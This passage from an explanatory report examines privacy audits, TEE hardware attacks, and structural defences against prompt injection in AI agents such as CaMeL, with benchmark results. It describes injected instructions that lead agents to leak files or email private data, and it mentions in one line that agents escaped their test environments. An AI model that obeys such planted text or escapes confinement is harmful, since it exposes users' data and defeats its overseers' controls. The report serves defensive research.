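Many of the audits had a statistical flaw. An attack scores each model or record and guesses that the target record was in the training data if the score is above some threshold. Many auditors tried several thresholds and reported the one that gave the highest lower bound on privacy loss, without correcting for this selection. The more thresholds they tried, the more likely it was that one would give a high bound by chance.

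Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect of picking the threshold after seeing the scores, using simulated scores for which they knew the true privacy loss. An audit at 95% confidence should overstate the loss at most 5% of the time, but these audits did so up to 19.4% of the time. A regulator using this method could wrongly accuse almost one in five companies whose software was correct.

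The remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure the attack on the rest, or to widen the confidence intervals to allow for the choice. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several earlier audits and recalculated the bounds. The table gives average lower bounds:

| Audit | Proved ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
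| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

Nasr and colleagues had already written in 2023 that such bounds are technically invalid but that reporting them had become common. The flaw did little visible harm because most audits fell so far short of the proved ε that even an inflated result rarely exceeded it. Part of the drop in the table comes from the corrections, which are more cautious than necessary. The attacks still work, and the old figures remain reasonable estimates of leakage. But anyone who uses an audit to accuse a vendor needs a valid bound, and the correction matters most at small values of ε, where the guarantees are strongest.

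### Errors in the code

Audits have found bugs in differential privacy code. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined the public code for a new training method that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. They found with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy its claimed privacy guarantee.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues planted bugs in training code to see which ones their audit would catch. The claimed ε was 1.27 for a single training step. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the audit showed that ε was above 35. Older audits showed less than 10, which could have suggested that some privacy remained. A second bug drew the noise from only 100 possible patterns. The official example for JAX, a popular programming library, had once reused its random numbers in a similar way.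 When the code added slightly too little noise, the new audit detected the problem at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17.

Attacks are a slow way to find bugs, and they don't show where the mistake is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs the code on a dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then changes one record and runs the code again, forcing each of those steps to return its earlier output. If anything else in the program still changes, private data have leaked without passing through a noise-adding step. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each of these steps differ between the two runs by more than the limit stated in the code.

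Cebere and colleagues applied the tool to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. The mistakes were often simple:

- **SmartNoise SDK** limited extreme values in the data, then calculated its statistics from the original data without the limits.
- **Diffprivlib** worked out how much noise a regression needed from the lower limit of each column and ignored the upper one. For ages from 0 to 100, one person can change a sum of squares by 10,000, but the code's answer would be 0, which calls for no noise.
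- **Opacus**, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records to set the batch size it expected. If the guarantee is supposed to hide whether someone is in the data, that number is private too. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

The leak in Opacus matters mainly for small datasets, while the one in SmartNoise could expose any patient with an extreme value. One error in SmartNoise SQL made the software overestimate the privacy loss, which did not reduce privacy. The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, but it tests only the datasets and code paths that someone thinks to try. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the 13 bugs they found are not a complete count.

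Some failures come from the computer's arithmetic. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the standard method of generating Laplace noise was unsafe on ordinary computers, and that all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable. The privacy proof assumes that noise can take any value, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the standard method can't produce some of the numbers they can store.

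As an exaggerated example, suppose a computer can generate only noise that is a multiple of 0.3. If the true count is 40, it can publish values such as 40.3, 40.6, 40.9 or 41.2. If the true count is 41, it can publish values such as 40.4, 40.7, 41 or 41.3. Anyone who sees 41.2 knows that the count was not 41, however large the noise usually is. In real software the gaps are in the last few digits, which people normally ignore but an attacker can read. Mironov's solution was to round the published answer to hide those digits, with a proof that covers the rounding.

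### Accounting for a different algorithm

Code can also add the right noise and still report the wrong ε. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the software samples each batch at random. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches, because this is faster and keeps the batches the same size. Developers have often shuffled the data but reported the ε for random sampling.

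Suppose one pass through the data has 1,000 steps. With random sampling, Maria's record joins each batch with probability 1/1,000, so the chance that it joins none of them is:

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

When training data is shuffled, each person's record is used exactly once per pass. An attacker who finds no trace of a record therefore has stronger evidence that it wasn't in the data than under random sampling, where a record can be left out of a whole pass by chance. Lynn Chua and colleagues showed in 2024 that the true ε under shuffling can be much larger than the ε calculated for random sampling. Developers can avoid the problem by sampling randomly, as the proof assumes, or by using a proof for shuffled data.

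An audit can easily miss an error in how the code chooses its batches. When Nasr and colleagues looked for bugs, they put their canary in every batch to test the noise separately from the sampling. They warned that their method would probably not catch such an error.

### The same ε with different memorisation

Even when ε is correct, a developer can't tell from it how much a particular model has memorised. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (ICML, 2025) studies language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD to the same ε and δ but with different settings, such as batch size, number of steps and learning rate. Some of these models memorised far more of their training data than others.

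This is consistent with the theorem, which sets an upper limit on privacy loss but doesn't predict how close a model will come to it. The learning rate, for example, isn't used to calculate ε. Training with a learning rate of zero leaves the model unchanged, so it reveals nothing about the new data, but it gets the same ε as a model that learned a great deal.

Developers usually fix ε and then choose the settings that give the best performance, which the study found often selects models that memorise more. Two companies can both truthfully report ε = 8 while their customers face different risks from current attacks. A developer who has several models with the same ε should therefore test each one for memorisation and use the results as one criterion for choosing between them. A low score shouldn't replace the guarantee, since it may only mean that the test was weak.

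### Questions for a vendor

A customer can rarely inspect a differential privacy implementation directly. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy doesn't support such a promise at any useful value of ε, because it only limits how much an attacker can learn.

NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge these claims. The guidelines arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid, in which each level depends on the ones below it. The stated guarantee is at the top, the things that can undermine it are in the middle, and the way the organisation collects its data is at the bottom. For a buyer, this leads to questions such as:

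- What are ε and δ, and do they protect a whole person or only one record?
- Which software adds the noise, and who has checked it?
- Who can see the data before the noise is added, and how are the data secured, including against side channels in the hardware?
- Does the organisation need to collect all these data in the first place?

The first question matters because a guarantee for each record gives much weaker protection to a person with many records.

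The buyer should ask whether the privacy accounting matches the way the software forms its batches, and whether the vendor's answer covers the version of the code now in use. If the vendor cites an audit, the buyer needs to know what the attacker could see, which records the auditor tried to detect, and whether the auditor fixed the threshold in advance. If an audit measures an ε of 0.3 against a claimed 4, the system may be sound and the attack weak, or the system may have a bug that the attack didn't reach.

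## What has replaced the promise that data never leave the device?

Google has changed how it trains Gboard, its phone keyboard, more than once since it announced federated learning. At first, phones trained a model on what people typed and sent Google the model updates, with no formal limit on what the updates or the finished model revealed. Google then added secure aggregation and differential privacy. In the newest system, phones upload encrypted training data rather than model updates, and only approved programs can decrypt the data.

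*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the middle stage. By then Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy, at values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD relies on random batches, but a server cannot pick phones at random when they are available only while idle and charging. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, which limits how often each phone takes part and correlates the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out as the updates accumulate.

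These guarantees protected users against anyone who obtained the finished model, but not against Google. Its server added the noise, and people outside the company had to trust that it did because they couldn't check. Each phone could instead add a share of the noise before secure aggregation, so that users wouldn't have to trust the server to add it. Google did this for a model that helps Android users select text, but the noise was too small for a meaningful guarantee, so the company tested the model for memorisation instead.

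### A new definition of federated learning

The 2019 paper *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had defined federated learning as a setting in which raw data stay where they are and participants send only focused updates. Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024 to define it by what it achieves for the participants, using four principles:

- **Data minimisation:** everyone involved sees as little as possible.
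- **Anonymisation:** released results reveal nothing unique to one person.
- **Transparency and control:** people can see how a system will use their data and can refuse.
- **Verifiability:** users or outside auditors can check the privacy claims.

Under this definition, data can leave the phone as long as its owner controls which programs may use them. The definition also changed for practical reasons. Phones could only train models of about 10 to 20 million parameters, and coordinating thousands of phones in each round caused constant failures.

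Google kept the name "federated learning" after dropping the requirement that data stay on the device. The name may therefore mislead users, who will probably still assume that their data stay on the phone. But Daly and colleagues wrote that the name had never been enough to describe a system's privacy, and the attacks on Gboard's updates support them, because an honest-but-curious server could recover the words even though the text stayed on the phone.

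### From the phone to the finished model

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google built on these principles. The system uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor hardware meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's own operator. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), a TEE divides responsibility among a cloud company that runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel that secures it, and a customer who controls the data. The hardware can also produce an attestation, signed evidence of the software it is running.

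Google's system connects the phone to the finished model in five steps:

1. **Access policy.** Google writes a policy containing the whole training program and the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the software that may run it. In a published example, the program stops with an error if its privacy loss would exceed a zCDP of 0.58.
2. **Transparency log.** Google signs the policy and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Phones accept only policies that appear in the log, so Google can't secretly give one user a different policy.
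3. **Key service.** A program running in TEEs creates the encryption keys and holds the matching decryption keys. The phone checks that its key came from a published version of this program, then encrypts its data and ties them to the policy.
4. **Attestation.** When training begins, the key service checks the attestation of the machine asking to decrypt the data. It refuses unless the software matches the policy. That machine then checks any others that it shares the work with.
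5. **Noisy release.** The program trains the model, adds noise and releases only the noisy result. The key service records the release.

The record prevents Google from repeating a step with fresh noise each time and averaging the noise away. The program still has to recover from crashes. If it releases a model every ten rounds and a machine fails in round 206, it can resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't resume from an earlier state, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time.

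Google can't get around this by deleting the record, because that would also destroy the decryption keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier use of the same key service, explains that the service stores the two together.

This design removes two weaknesses of secure aggregation. The phones no longer train a model the server sends them, so the server can't isolate one user by sending everyone else a different model. Fake participants also can't weaken the noise, because the program adds the full amount itself.

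Google can even keep some of the processing code secret. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), the original proposal for the system, points out that differential privacy limits each person's influence on the result, whatever their data contain. Secret code may therefore transform the data first, as long as it processes one person's data at a time and retains nothing between people. Otherwise, it could replace a thousand other people's data with copies of one person's, and noise meant to hide one contribution would have to hide a thousand.

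### What outsiders can and cannot check

The phone checks that Google signed and published the policy, but not whether the policy protects privacy. Someone else has to read the program, rebuild the software from its source code and confirm that the hashes match. If Google published a program that added no noise, phones would accept it, and the only safeguard would be the chance that an outsider would notice.

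Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but the production system did not require one when they revised their paper in March 2025. Without that requirement, people may rely on a system that outsiders can verify but nobody competent has checked. The bugs in open-source privacy libraries show that mistakes can remain in public code for years.

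Two other parts are harder to check. Google also writes the phone software that performs these tests. It publishes the source code, but confirming that a particular phone runs that code takes considerable effort. The key service is also supposed to erase its keys after a set period, such as 30 days, which makes the uploads unreadable. A TEE has no trustworthy clock of its own, so outsiders can't verify that the erasure happens on time.

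Google has replaced the promise that data never leave the device with one that outsiders can check. The server used to receive only updates, and outsiders could see almost nothing of what it did. It now stores users' encrypted training data, and outsiders can read the training program. If the encryption or the hardware fails, an attacker gets the data directly, without gradient inversion.

### What Google gained

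The new system trains on more people's data. Under the old one, Google trained a Japanese language model over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during that time, only 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Under the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Using every upload should make the model more representative, because the old system was more likely to use phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

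Collecting all the data before training also improves privacy, because the program can use each upload as rarely as possible and leave the longest possible gap between uses. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone's data appeared at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, it could appear eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise to reach the same privacy guarantee (a zCDP of 0.232).

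Daly and colleagues then compared the new English model with the one in production, in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The values of ε below come from the conversion formula given earlier, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰:

| English model | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same. Google describes the privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true when measured in zCDP, but ε fell by less than half. An ε of 4.7 still lets a worst-case attacker become almost certain after a rare, revealing output. Averaged over all outputs, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most about 63% of the time with Gaussian noise at these budgets, compared with 71% for the old model.

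These are good results, although Google measured them on its own product and outsiders can check only the privacy budget. The redesign was also partly meant to allow larger models, which it hasn't yet produced. The biggest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, which phones could already handle. Much larger ones will probably need graphics processors with similar protections.

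### Attacks on the hardware

The safety claim for a TEE is also architectural, since the processor is supposed to separate protected data from everything else on the machine. Google's system runs on two types of TEE, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and researchers have attacked both.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. They built the device for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because these server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same value. An observer who sees a value repeated at one location knows that the data were the same, and can gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original data. Intel's older design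 for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte.

The researchers extracted a secret key at the root of a fully updated Intel machine's attestations. They could then sign an attestation for software running without protection. They demonstrated this on several real applications, including one for language models. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on AMD's latest processors.

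Nobody has reported using the attack on Gboard, but a forged attestation would undermine the third and fourth steps of Google's chain. A phone might encrypt its data for an impostor, or the key service might give an impostor the decryption keys, while the policy in the public log still looked correct.

Other attacks need only control of the host, the software that starts and manages the protected programs. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts to a language model running inside Intel's TDX. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each word or piece of a word in a table. The host can't read the table, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokeniser uses. Since the table's layout is public, the order of the lookups reveals the words.

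The prompts recovered from a single recording had an average similarity to the originals of 91.5% for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. This kind of leak, in which an observer learns a secret from indirect signs such as timing or memory use, is called a side channel. The experiments did not test keyboard training, but any program that looks up words in an ordinary table could have the same problem.

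*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for AMD's processors that records side channels on production hardware and estimates how much they reveal. The toolkit can show when a protected program requests a block of memory, whether that block holds data or code, and when an encrypted value changes. Several of the *SNPeek* researchers and some of the *TDXRay* researchers work at Google, so the company has been testing the kind of hardware it relies on.

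Manufacturers have patched some leaks, with mixed success. In one family of attacks, the host interrupts a protected program after every instruction to watch it more closely. Intel released an update that stopped all known attacks of this kind. *TDXploit*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, then reported an attack that exploited the update to follow the program with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than before the update. Like MemGuard and the other defences tuned to a single attack, the update had worked only against attacks designed without taking it into account.

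*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Each of these chips holds a root secret, from which it derives a different signing key for each version of its internal software. A customer can therefore reject a machine that is running an old version with known flaws. Shen and Qin used a flaw in an old version to extract the root secret, which lets an attacker sign reports as if they came from any version, including the newest. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, so newer generations may be safe from it.

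### Which attackers the makers exclude

AMD and Intel responded to the TEE.fail attack on 28 October 2025. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise kept its existing exclusion of such attacks. Intel also excludes side channels like those in *TDXRay* from its threat model and leaves software developers to deal with them.

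AMD, by contrast, told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because their attack first had to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is unconvincing, because AMD had protected against that flaw by letting customers recognise and reject the old software, and the attack defeats that protection by making old software look new.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for some customers. A hospital that rents a server may trust the cloud company to lock its building and screen its technicians, and want protection only from hackers and other tenants. But the main attraction of Google's new system is that users shouldn't have to trust Google, which runs the data centres. Google can open the machines and controls the host software, and the manufacturers' exclusions leave both kinds of access open.

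Eichner and colleagues acknowledged that their original proposal was not fully robust against a malicious data-centre operator. They excluded physical attacks partly because these required "a very high degree of sophistication", a reason that is weaker now that a hobbyist can carry one out for $1,000. Cheu and colleagues assume that the company may try to interfere, but add that their system does not yet protect against side channels. They also assume that the company and the chip manufacturer don't collude.

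The best argument for the design is that data leak only if the hardware fails and someone with the right access exploits the failure. This protects against a curious analyst or an intruder who steals the stored files. It also makes misuse harder for Google, since employees would have to attack the company's own machines, which is much more difficult to do by accident or explain away than reading a log file.

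The guarantee is considerably weaker against Google as a determined attacker than the word "provably" in the papers' titles suggests. The proof covers the noise, but the secrecy of the data before the noise is added depends on hardware whose makers don't promise that it will resist attacks by its owner. Since TEE.fail, some blockchain networks have begun to check that their TEEs are in physically secure places, but this doesn't protect the data from whoever owns the place.

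### Hiding the side channels

Google's researchers have started to close some of the gaps. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) lists six side channels that an insider could use to get around differential privacy in Google's system for collecting statistics.

One leak came from the length of encrypted messages. Suppose analysts want to know how many people use each app on each type of phone. Several machines each count part of the data and send their encrypted partial tables to another machine, which adds the noise. An insider can arrange for one table to contain only one real person and fake users who are all on Android. In the researchers' example, the encrypted table was 190 bytes long if the real person used Reddit on Android, a combination already in the table. If the person used Reddit on an iPhone, the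 table needed a new row and grew to 217 bytes. The insider could tell the two cases apart without decrypting anything, and the noise added later did not prevent this.

The solution was to add random padding to each message so that its length satisfies differential privacy. Google has added this to its open-source code, and the relative overhead shrinks as tables grow. A second side channel was the amount of memory a program uses, which jumps when a table outgrows its space. Bell-Clark and colleagues designed a table that grows at slightly random moments, but had not yet implemented it.

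They left the other four as open problems: the timing of messages, the pattern of access to data, the pattern of access to code, and changes in encrypted memory. One of these, the pattern of access to data, is the most damaging leak demonstrated so far, and the attack on language-model prompts relied on it. Known techniques can hide which parts of memory a program uses, but they slow it down. The two defences also apply only to programs that add up numbers in groups, a much simpler task than training a language model.

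### Encryption inside the protected hardware

A more ambitious response is to ensure that breaking a TEE reveals no individual data. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a system in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that runs a new form of secure aggregation inside TEEs. Individual data stay encrypted even there, and the server decrypts only the total.

The principle can be illustrated with Ana, Ben and Cleo, who hold the values 3, 5 and 7. Each now adds a secret key of their own:

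- Ana sends 3 + 20 = 23.
- Ben sends 5 + 30 = 35.
- Cleo sends 7 + 40 = 47.

The server adds the messages and gets 105. A small committee of other phones helps it compute the sum of the keys, 90, without revealing any individual key. The server subtracts 90 and gets 15, the correct total. The real protocol uses much stronger encryption and adds noise to the total for differential privacy. Each phone sends its data in a single message, whereas the older protocol needed phones to stay online for several rounds.

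The two layers protect against different failures. If someone breaks the TEE, the encryption still hides each person's value. The TEE gives outsiders evidence that the server is running the published protocol. An attacker would have to defeat both to read one person's data. The encryption depends on enough of the committee's phones following the protocol, but not on the chip manufacturer's threat model.

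Google planned to use the system first to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports warnings about unwanted content. So far the method can compute only fairly simple totals. Gboard's new training system still has to decrypt people's text inside the TEE, because nobody has an efficient way to train a language model on data that stay encrypted. The most sensitive data therefore have fewer layers of protection. Google could add a layer by returning to training on the phone and encrypting the updates, but it would lose much of the coverage and speed it gained.

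### Private answers from the cloud

Companies make similar claims for AI assistants that are too large to run on a phone. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing followed in 2025. All three process a user's request on a server that is supposed to prevent the company from reading it. Daly and colleagues (2026) note that these systems use trusted execution environments (TEEs) or similar designs, but differ in what they guarantee and how much outsiders can inspect.

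These services depend on the hardware even more than Gboard does. When Google trains a keyboard model, differential privacy limits what the model reveals about any one person, even if everyone can see the model. An assistant has to answer one person's question, so it can't protect that person's data by combining it with other people's. If someone can observe the request inside the server, no other guarantee protects the data.

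The prompt-recovery attack is the most relevant here. Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about it in November 2025. They tested only Intel's TDX, so their results don't show that a service on other hardware, such as Apple's own chips, leaks in the same way. They built a tokeniser whose memory use looks the same whatever the user types, with an acceptable loss of speed. This fixes the leak they demonstrated, but developers would have to look for similar leaks in every other part of the software that handles a prompt.

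## What has testing shown about AI safety measures that rest on structure?

Developers also make structural claims about the safety of AI systems. A company might call an email assistant safe because the part that chooses its actions never reads the emails. It might say that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because engineers left the relevant facts out of the training data or removed them from the finished model. Researchers have tested all three arguments. Test environments that confine AI agents are also structural safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of theirs.

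### Instructions hidden in data

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, send messages or pay bills. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. An agent asked to summarise an inbox could send the user's private files to a stranger.

The weakness arises because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into website forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the visitor's text, so the database could not run the text as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that marks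 which sentences are instructions, so a model can't reliably separate them from the rest of the text.

Many developers have instead trained models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Like the privacy defences without a proof, these models did well against fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against manipulated prompts, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in which repeated attempts raised the success rate of attacks on a coding agent from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred.

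### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in 2025. It assumes that injected text will sometimes fool a model, and limits what can happen next. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- **The privileged model** sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
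- **The quarantined model** reads the outside text and returns values, such as a name or a summary. It can't use tools.
- **The interpreter** runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a set of rules before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to the lawyer named in some meeting notes. The program reads the notes, has the quarantined model find the lawyer's address, and emails the contract to that address. If an attacker has added "delete all files" to the notes, the agent deletes nothing, because the program has no step that deletes files.

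Separating the two models would not stop the attacker from replacing the lawyer's address with their own. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If a rule allows contracts to go only to addresses the user has approved, the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user for approval.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the program. The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, and protection against a swapped address also depends on correct labels and rules. The agent is useful only if the privileged model can write the whole program before seeing any of the data.

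The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks. Researchers combine these with attacks to make 629 test cases. In the published results cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack within its threat model. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL's threat model leaves out some harms. Its designers acknowledged that an injection can still make a summary false, and they demonstrated two side channels. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL treats it as trusted. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything.

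Designers sometimes weaken such systems on purpose to keep them usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of FIDES, a similar system. FIDES has an option that lets yes-or-no values pass a rule that would block longer text, because each value can have only a limited effect. But twenty such values together can pick out one of a million possibilities. FIDES's designers left the option off in their evaluation.

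### What the separation costs

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revises its text after seeing which earlier versions worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. CaMeL stopped every attack on banking and Slack tasks with all five models, and let through less than 6% of attacks on travel tasks. This is good evidence for CaMeL's structure, but the attacker did not know which defence it faced, so the test was weaker than a fully adaptive attack.

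CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 95.2% to 23.8%, although the share of travel tasks completed stayed at 55.0%.

These defenses reduce an agent's usefulness even more when it has to change its plan after reading something. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require it, and includes harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table shows the results as percentages. Progent limits which tools the agent may use and updates the limits as it works, while DRIFT plans first and checks any departures from the plan.

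| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| PIGuard (GPT-4o) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Progent (GPT-4o) | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT (GPT-4o) | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta SecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

CaMeL blocked every attack in this test, but the agent also did nothing useful. The agent's failure was almost inevitable because every task required something CaMeL forbids, so the result does not show how often CaMeL would fail in an ordinary office.

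Meta SecAlign offers the best balance in the table, and Li and colleagues consider such training a more practical defence. But they tested it with a fixed attack, which had succeeded only 1.9% of the time against the same model on AgentDojo. The training lowered the attack success rate by only three percentage points, from 11.9% for the original Llama model. A company that chooses this defence gets a much more useful agent but no protection against an attacker who studies the defence.

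Ma and colleagues found that agents were most vulnerable to attack when the user's request was vaguest. The fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and 43.3% of the time when the request spelled out every detail. CaMeL can't plan for the vague requests in advance, so it is most useful for tasks that were already less exposed.

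Structural defences have faced far fewer adaptive attacks than trained ones. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, with an adaptive attack, using a small open model and three repeated runs. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one, as the researchers partly concede. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools on the same principle.

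### Agents that give work to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives instructions to another. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL.

In their example, a coordinating agent has one agent fetch job applications from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL without its optional rules about data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the last agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Text planted in the database then made that agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. As with secure aggregation, the guarantee held for each part, but the larger system gave one part input that an attacker could influence.

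The researchers proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if some tool returns untrusted text and the agents can freely use results in later requests. Their solution splits each request into instructions and values that came from tools. The interpreter rejects a request if its instructions depend on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the values.

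Tests of the solution used 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with split requests. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all through the gap between agents. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so these attacks were probably too weak to test the best models.

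The drop in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Splitting the requests reduced the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

### Plans for a screen nobody has seen

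Two of CaMeL's designers, Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, also worked on a version for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, described in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do. So the planner wrote branches in advance for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

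An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the agent took a branch meant for another situation and possibly ended up on a malicious website. CaMeL's data rules help little here, because they can allow or forbid an email to a named person but can't determine in advance what a click at a certain point on the screen will do. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this problem to work only some of the time.

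CaMeL also can't easily enforce a requirement about a whole task, such as closing every security incident before finishing, because it checks each action when it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a simplified model of all its possible paths and check such requirements before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and tries again. Because of the simplification, the check can reject some safe programs, and it doesn't protect against false information that the agent reads while the program runs.

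### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Anybody can download and change an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor its use or take it back, and a user can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Removing the refusals should help the user much less if the model never learned the dangerous facts. This assumes that the developer can recognise the relevant documents before training and that nobody supplies the facts later.

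In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They listed terms connected with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. Another version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore flagged documents that looked harmless.

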